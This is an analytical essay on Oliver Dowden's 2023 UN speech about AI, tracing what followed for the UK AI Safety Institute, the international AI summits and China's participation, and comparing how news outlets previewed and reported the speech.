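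Reynolds's concern is reasonable, because Britain depends on foreign models. Dowden told the Assembly that "we have the frontier technology companies", but the main one, Google DeepMind, has an American owner. Still, the available evidence suggests a smaller effect than Reynolds fears. Smith, who opposes the amendment, cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that, compared with the United States, companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain, which has no frontier AI law, and 11% in the European Union, which has one. That difference of four percentage points matters, but it is far from a complete loss of access. A British law with a power to halt releases might provoke a stronger reaction.

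The EU has come closer than anyone else to regulating AI in parallel with its development. It was already negotiating its AI Act when Dowden spoke, and the act entered into force in August 2024. In spring 2026, the European Commission was still consulting on how to decide which systems count as high-risk, according to Osborne Clarke.

### Who marks the homework?

"Tech companies must not mark their own homework," Dowden said, and Britain has done more on this request than on any other. The government had already set up the Frontier AI Taskforce that year, with £100 million and the technology investor Ian Hogarth in charge. Its advisers included Bengio; Anne Keast-Butler, the head of the intelligence agency GCHQ; Matt Collins, the deputy national security adviser; and Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher whose organisation had tested GPT-4 for dangerous abilities before its release.

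Dowden was careful to say only that the Taskforce was "developing the capacity" for red-teaming, which means testing a system by deliberately trying to make it fail or do harm. The Taskforce had few researchers, and the companies had only promised it early or priority access to their models. A month later Sunak said that "the only people testing the safety of AI" were still the organisations developing it.

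Dowden hoped the Taskforce would become permanent, and very soon it did. Sunak announced in the same October speech that Britain would establish an AI Safety Institute, and the Taskforce became that institute. At Bletchley, companies and "like-minded governments" agreed to work together on testing new models before release (Sunak, 2023, *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*). The United States announced its own institute, and several other countries followed. These steps partly delivered the "international offer" Dowden had wanted.

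In February 2025 the Labour government renamed the British body the AI Security Institute and narrowed its job. Sunak had promised it would examine everything from bias and misinformation to the most extreme risks. Kyle told it to concentrate on security and crime, and not to work on bias or free speech. The change brought the Institute's work closer to Dowden's speech, in which he hadn't mentioned bias.

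The Institute now has more than 100 technical specialists, Narayan (2026) told Parliament in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*. In October 2026 it was evaluating the latest models and working with the National Cyber Security Centre on how to respond when AI agents cause a serious incident, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). It has also produced results that ministers would otherwise have had to rely on the companies for. For example, Constantin mentions its finding that two OpenAI tools beat its hardest hacking test in five hours.

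But the Institute tests what the companies choose to show it. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee called its work invaluable but noted that it is not a regulator. Voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee that the Institute sees a model before release or hears about an incident, or that a company will act when the two disagree about safety. Kyle had planned to make the Institute independent of his department, but that depended on the bill that never appeared.

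This arrangement also gives the government a reason to avoid stronger powers. Officials fear that the Institute could lose its early access to American models if the government creates a regulator, according to a Guardian report that Constantin cites. Reynolds went further and said that legally requiring independent testing would be counterproductive. Companies are no longer the only ones testing their models, but they still decide what to submit for outside testing.

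### More often than once a year

Dowden said that AI was moving too fast for the summit to be "a one-off, or even an annual gathering". Governments have held three more summits in the series since Bletchley:

| Summit | Opened | Days since the previous one |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park | 1 November 2023 | – |
| Seoul | 21 May 2024 | 202 |
| Paris | 10 February 2025 | 265 |
| New Delhi | 16 February 2026 | 371 |

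The average gap between summits is 279 days, about nine months, so Dowden nominally got what he asked for. However, each gap has been longer than the one before, and the latest exceeded a year. Sunak announced at Bletchley that Korea and France would both host summits in 2024, but the French one was delayed until 2025. Switzerland plans to host the next in 2027.

The subject of the summits has also changed. In Seoul, sixteen companies promised to publish the level of risk at which they would refuse to develop or deploy a model, which was in the spirit of Dowden's speech. France's AI Action Summit and India's AI Impact Summit then gave much more attention to investment and public benefit. Britain and the United States refused to sign the final statement in Paris. The British government complained that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and included too little about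 national security.

### China and the new multilateralism

Dowden wanted a "new form of multilateralism" because companies as well as states would have to take part. The first result was the Bletchley Declaration, which 28 countries and the EU signed at the Bletchley summit on 1 November 2023. They recognised that frontier AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and resolved to cooperate on understanding it, but accepted no binding obligations. Participants also agreed to an international scientific report on AI, modelled on the work of the UN's climate panel, and Bengio became its chair. The first full edition came out in January 2025.

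The signatories included the United States and China, though China's presence had been in doubt. The Financial Times noted that the British government had first described the summit as a meeting of "like-minded countries". By September it had invited China, which angered Conservative MPs, partly because news had just broken that police had arrested a parliamentary researcher on suspicion of spying for Beijing. (Prosecutors dropped the case in 2025.) Liz Truss, Sunak's predecessor, urged him to reconsider and work with allies instead, according to Chatham House's *Balancing China's role in the UK's AI agenda* (2023).

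Dowden was in an awkward position because he wanted China to attend Britain's AI summit but also told the Assembly it was important to build testing capacity in "liberal, democratic countries". He argued that openness and free expression produce good technology and are just as essential to making it safe. He told the Financial Times that he was "totally clear about the national security implications of China" but didn't think "meaningful multilateralism" was possible without China. Britain was still "working through" what China's participation would involve.

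The UK invited China but split the summit to limit its participation. Dowden confirmed that China had accepted, according to LBC's *China has accepted UK invite to AI summit, says Dowden* (2023). He also said that "it might not be appropriate for China to join" some sessions among like-minded countries, a remark quoted in a critical commentary on MR Online. China signed the declaration on the first day. On the second, when Sunak announced the testing agreement, the organisers largely kept Chinese delegates out of the public events.

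This was a sensible compromise. Countries can agree that a danger exists without showing each other their most sensitive security work, and they have some interests in common. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) points out that no government wants terrorists to be able to build a biological weapon easily, whichever country's model helps them. But because the model could come from any country, testing only among friendly countries leaves part of the risk unexamined. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee warned that Chinese developers increasingly release their models' weights openly, and that such models are cheap, easy to adopt and hard to control once released. The Institute's agreements with American companies would do little about those models, and so would a British duty to test before release.

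The UN has since built institutions that do include everyone. On 22 September 2024, exactly a year after Dowden spoke, member states adopted the Global Digital Compact, which committed them to creating a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The General Assembly created both in August 2025. The panel's 40 experts serve in a personal capacity and summarise the evidence without prescribing policy. The Assembly appointed them in February 2026, with the United States voting against. Governments and others can discuss AI in the Dialogue, but it can't make rules. The Assembly scheduled its meetings for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027.

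Dowden probably deserves little credit for either body. He asked for no new UN institution, and said Britain would work on AI with "like-minded allies in the United Nations" and through the G7, the OECD and the Global Partnership on AI. His successors have announced more ambitious plans. Breese reports that Burnham has promised to use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to begin work on a "new global code" for AI. The Commons committee is collecting evidence on a global convention on AI safety, a kind of treaty that Dowden did not propose.

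## How was the speech received?

Newspapers reported the speech before Dowden gave it. The government had sent extracts to journalists, and the first stories appeared at 12:01 a.m. London time on the Friday. Anyone who read only these stories would have thought the speech was about slow regulation. A second batch followed that night, from reporters who had heard him speak or read the full text.

### What the previews led with

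Wingate's preview for the Press Association news agency, *AI advances outstripping global regulation, Oliver Dowden to warn at UN* (2023), began with Dowden's line that "global regulation is falling behind current advances". UKTN's *AI advances risk outpacing regulators, warns deputy PM* focused on the same warning. Both articles quoted his remarks about the starting gun and "retrospective regulation", and Wingate also quoted his remarks about homework and country-sized companies.

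Neither quoted anything about extinction, superintelligence or losing control of AI, and nor did BBC News' *AI risks destabilising world, deputy PM to tell UN*. Reporters at three outlets are unlikely to have ignored a minister's warning about human extinction, so the government had probably left it out of the extracts. It may have done so to get a first day of headlines about regulation, or just to have something new for the evening.

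The previews also contained claims that don't match what Dowden said in New York. BBC News opened with a warning that AI could "destabilise the world order" unless governments acted, and Wingate's second sentence made much the same point. Dowden never used that word, but said AI would change "relations between nations – fundamentally", which could be a change for the better. "Destabilise" probably came from the government's own summary of the speech, since neither outlet put it in quotation marks and two newsrooms are unlikely to have chosen it independently.

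Before the speech, The Guardian said that Dowden would urge an international regulatory system, which might have led readers to expect a proposal for a world regulator. In the speech, he wanted countries to work together on guardrails and governance but never specified a system.

The technology news site Verdict reported that Dowden's advance comments warned of disruption to jobs. He gave no such warning in the speech. BBC News had listed lost jobs, misinformation and discrimination as fears that people have about AI, but in its own words, not his. Verdict's reporter may have mistakenly attributed the BBC's words to Dowden.

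In a preview of the speech, Wingate quoted an intelligible version of the sentence on national security, which is garbled in the text later published on GOV.UK.

### What the reports led with

By 11.30 that night the Press Association had a completely different story. Daly (2023), in *There is a risk humans could lose control of AI machines*, led with the danger of losing control of AI, which Dowden had mentioned in nine words near the end of a list. This was a reasonable choice, since it was the most alarming thing in the speech and no deputy prime minister had said it at the General Assembly before. But Daly also wrote that Dowden "laid out a dystopian future", which he did not do. Dowden named some risks and quoted a one-sentence statement about extinction, without describing how any of it would happen.

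Daly also made one of Dowden's claims stronger. Dowden had said that "many argue" AI's creators don't know how it works. Daly reported that the creators themselves "have admitted" that they can't explain some of the ways AI learns. Some developers had said similar things, but Dowden didn't quote them.

The Associated Press focused more on what Britain wanted. Its story, as published by Newsday (2023), began with Britain pitching itself "as a ready leader" in the international response to AI. Dowden's direct pitch, from "determined to be in the vanguard" to the heritage of the Industrial Revolution, takes up only about 90 words of the speech. Still, the agency judged Britain's motive well, and it also reported that the UN was setting up its own advisory board on AI, which Dowden had not mentioned. António Guterres had told the Assembly on the Tuesday that he would appoint the board's members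 that month.

The agency wrongly reported that the European Union had "passed" its AI regulations that year. In June 2023 the European Parliament had only adopted its position for negotiations with the member states' governments. They reached a deal in December, and Parliament gave its final approval in March 2024. The agency's own story mentioned an open letter from Airbus, Heineken and other companies asking the EU to reconsider the rules, which suggested they were not yet final. The mistake makes Dowden's complaint about slow regulation look weaker than it was, because the EU still had no AI law in force in September 2023.

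The UN's own news service headlined its report *World must pass ‘AI stress test’, UK Deputy PM says, announcing summit* (2023), but Dowden didn't say "stress test". He called AI "a bracing test for the multilateral system", meaning a test of whether governments could cooperate. UN News also quoted him as saying that governments must act "at great speed". That wording is in the script Britain filed, so the writer was probably working from it.

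UN News credited Tim Berners-Lee with inventing email, a confusion that began with Dowden, who had compared the world's position to that of "Tim Berners-Lee before the first email was sent". Berners-Lee invented the World Wide Web in 1989, whereas people were sending email between computers by 1971.

Outlets further from London and New York followed the order of the speech more closely. Arab News' *UK deputy PM warns of risks of AI in UN speech* (2023) opened with the risks and moved directly to Dowden's condemnation of the Russian invasion, which Daly, the Associated Press and UN News all left out. It renamed the meeting at Bletchley the "Global AI Summit". The Turkish newspaper Cumhuriyet ran the headline *UK warns of risks posed by AI, calling for joint action*.

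The UN's press office made the 19-minute speech sound cheerful, while the Press Association made it sound dystopian. The press office's summary of the day, *Weighing Benefits, Risks of Digital Revolution, Speakers in General Assembly Urge Action*, introduced Dowden with the words "On a positive note" and quoted his promise that AI could improve or even solve every challenge before the Assembly. The previous paragraph was about burnings of the Qur'an, so the writer may only have wanted a change of mood. But the longer account further down also omits extinction and loss of control, and mentions only "extreme risks".

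Most people who read about the speech in English probably read one of the two agency stories, so a handful of reporters and editors decided how it was presented to them. LBC's *There is a risk humans could lose control of AI machines* (2023) used the same text as Daly's story on the Independent's website and appeared four minutes later. City AM also used that text. The Associated Press story ran in a Long Island newspaper and in Asharq Al-Awsat, a pan-Arab daily.

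### Comment from companies and a think tank

Those who commented in the press before Dowden spoke were responding at most to the extracts. The ones who backed him supported rules and international talks. None of them had yet heard the passages about extinction and losing control.

Several of them also had a commercial interest in AI. Jaeger Glucina, managing director and chief of staff at Luminance, which sells AI software to lawyers, told Verdict that Britain's ambition to lead on regulation had "never been clearer". But she also made the sharpest criticism in the coverage, saying that before Britain could think about leading the global conversation, it "must first establish its own regulatory position", ideally one that would attract investment in AI. An AI company has an interest in clear rules that favour investment, but the weakness she identified was real, because Dowden's government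 had no plans for an AI law.

Oseloka Obiora, chief technology officer of the cyber security firm RiverSafe, thought it right to call for new global standards "to prevent the AI ticking timebomb from exploding". He complained that businesses were adopting AI while neglecting basic security checks. That may well have been true, but RiverSafe also had a commercial interest in businesses worrying about security. Verdict and UKTN printed an identical sentence from him, which suggests a prepared statement sent to several newsrooms.

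BBC News quoted Marc Warner, who runs the British AI company Faculty and had sat on a council that advised the government on AI. He was "not super-worried" by the systems of the time but thought governments should prepare for more powerful ones. Warner had followed AI safety for more than a decade and said that two or three years earlier "nobody cared". He considered a serious international conversation already a success. He also thought Britain could lead in AI safety technology if it was willing to fund it, because so little money was going into the field.

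Yasmin Afina of Chatham House, the international affairs think tank, doubted that a quick agreement was possible. She said that countries had taken many years to agree on anything about nuclear weapons, and that agreeing on AI wouldn't be easy either because it was so complex and so different. She has been right so far, as governments still have no binding global agreement on AI. She also said that smaller countries, ethnic minorities and marginalised communities needed a real say, or "they will just be left out". Dowden's new multilateralism included technology companies, but he said much less about how small countries would take part.

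### The hall that day

Several leaders of small countries also talked about AI in the general debate that Friday. Most of them came before Dowden, who spoke between Tonga's prime minister and Singapore's foreign minister. Leaders generally bring prepared texts to the debate, so their remarks are best read as evidence of their governments' priorities, not as replies to Britain.

Vivian Balakrishnan of Singapore spoke next and had the most to say about AI. He told the Assembly that the world was on the verge of a new stage, with AI agents able "to negotiate and transact with each other and humans". This explained the word "agentic", which Dowden had used once without defining it. Three years later, agents of this kind are in everyday use. Balakrishnan also worried about war, saying that autonomous weapons were already here and that countries could deploy them so fast that leaders would have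 very little time to make decisions. He wanted governments to hold their dialogue on AI at the UN, whereas Dowden was inviting a selected group to Bletchley.

Gaston Browne, prime minister of Antigua and Barbuda, called for a legally binding ban on lethal autonomous weapons by 2026. Smugglers bring most of the Caribbean's illegal guns from the United States, and Browne feared that organised criminals would get autonomous weapons next. Guterres had proposed that deadline in July, and he repeated it two weeks after the debate in a joint appeal with the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross, according to Human Rights Watch (2023). Governments are going to miss it. They have been discussing these weapons in Geneva since 2014, under a UN convention on conventional weapons, and still have no treaty.

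Browne also said that the nations that thrived on the Industrial Revolution did so "on the backs of ...". A few hours later, Dowden listed "the heritage of the Industrial Revolution" among Britain's qualifications for leading on AI. He can't have meant this as a reply, but it was an unfortunate choice of words for that audience.

In her *Address to the 78th United Nations General Assembly* (2023), Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, gave AI one paragraph. She wanted a regulatory framework and supported Guterres's work on one, mainly because she feared what AI and fake news would do to democracy. But she recognised that AI was "not in the immediate focal point of many", because the climate crisis was "taking out all of the oxygen". She spent far more time on climate, debt, hunger and Haiti, whereas Dowden gave AI priority over these subjects.

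Other leaders expressed views closer to Dowden's. Robert Abela of Malta wanted global action to make AI "a global good" and described six pilot projects in public services, from health care to traffic. Benjamin Netanyahu of Israel said that nations must deal with AI's dangers quickly and together. The head of Andorra's government, speaking about climate change, used Dowden's exact phrase when he asked for "a new form of multilateralism".

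Access was a more basic worry. Lesotho's prime minister said that rural communities still struggled to make full use of digital tools, and Balakrishnan pointed out that more than two billion people had no internet connection. Dowden had called AI "open to everyone", but people who are offline can't use it.

### Afterwards

The speech seems to have provoked very little argument. Labour had attacked Sunak for staying away, but little public response to what Dowden said in his place has been found from Labour or any other opposition party. Little has been found from campaign groups or writers on AI safety either, though they might have been expected to notice a senior minister quoting the extinction statement at the UN. Digital Watch, which follows internet policy, summarised the speech without comment.

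The timing probably reduced the attention the speech received. Dowden finished late on a Friday night, London time, after previews had reported much of the news in it. Other governments did not have to take a position, because no vote followed. Within six weeks Sunak had given a longer speech on AI and hosted the summit, which gave critics of British policy better material.

Scholars appear to have cited the speech rarely. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a legal article arguing that states have an international obligation to regulate AI, cites Dowden as evidence that politicians are "waking up to the gravity of the threat", alongside a warning that Guterres gave at Davos in January 2024. It attributes to Dowden the words "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI", but he was quoting the extinction statement, which he had introduced with "and I quote". The article also cites the original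 statement, so the same sentence appears as both a warning from experts and a warning from a politician. Dowden did endorse the statement, so he is still fair evidence of political concern.
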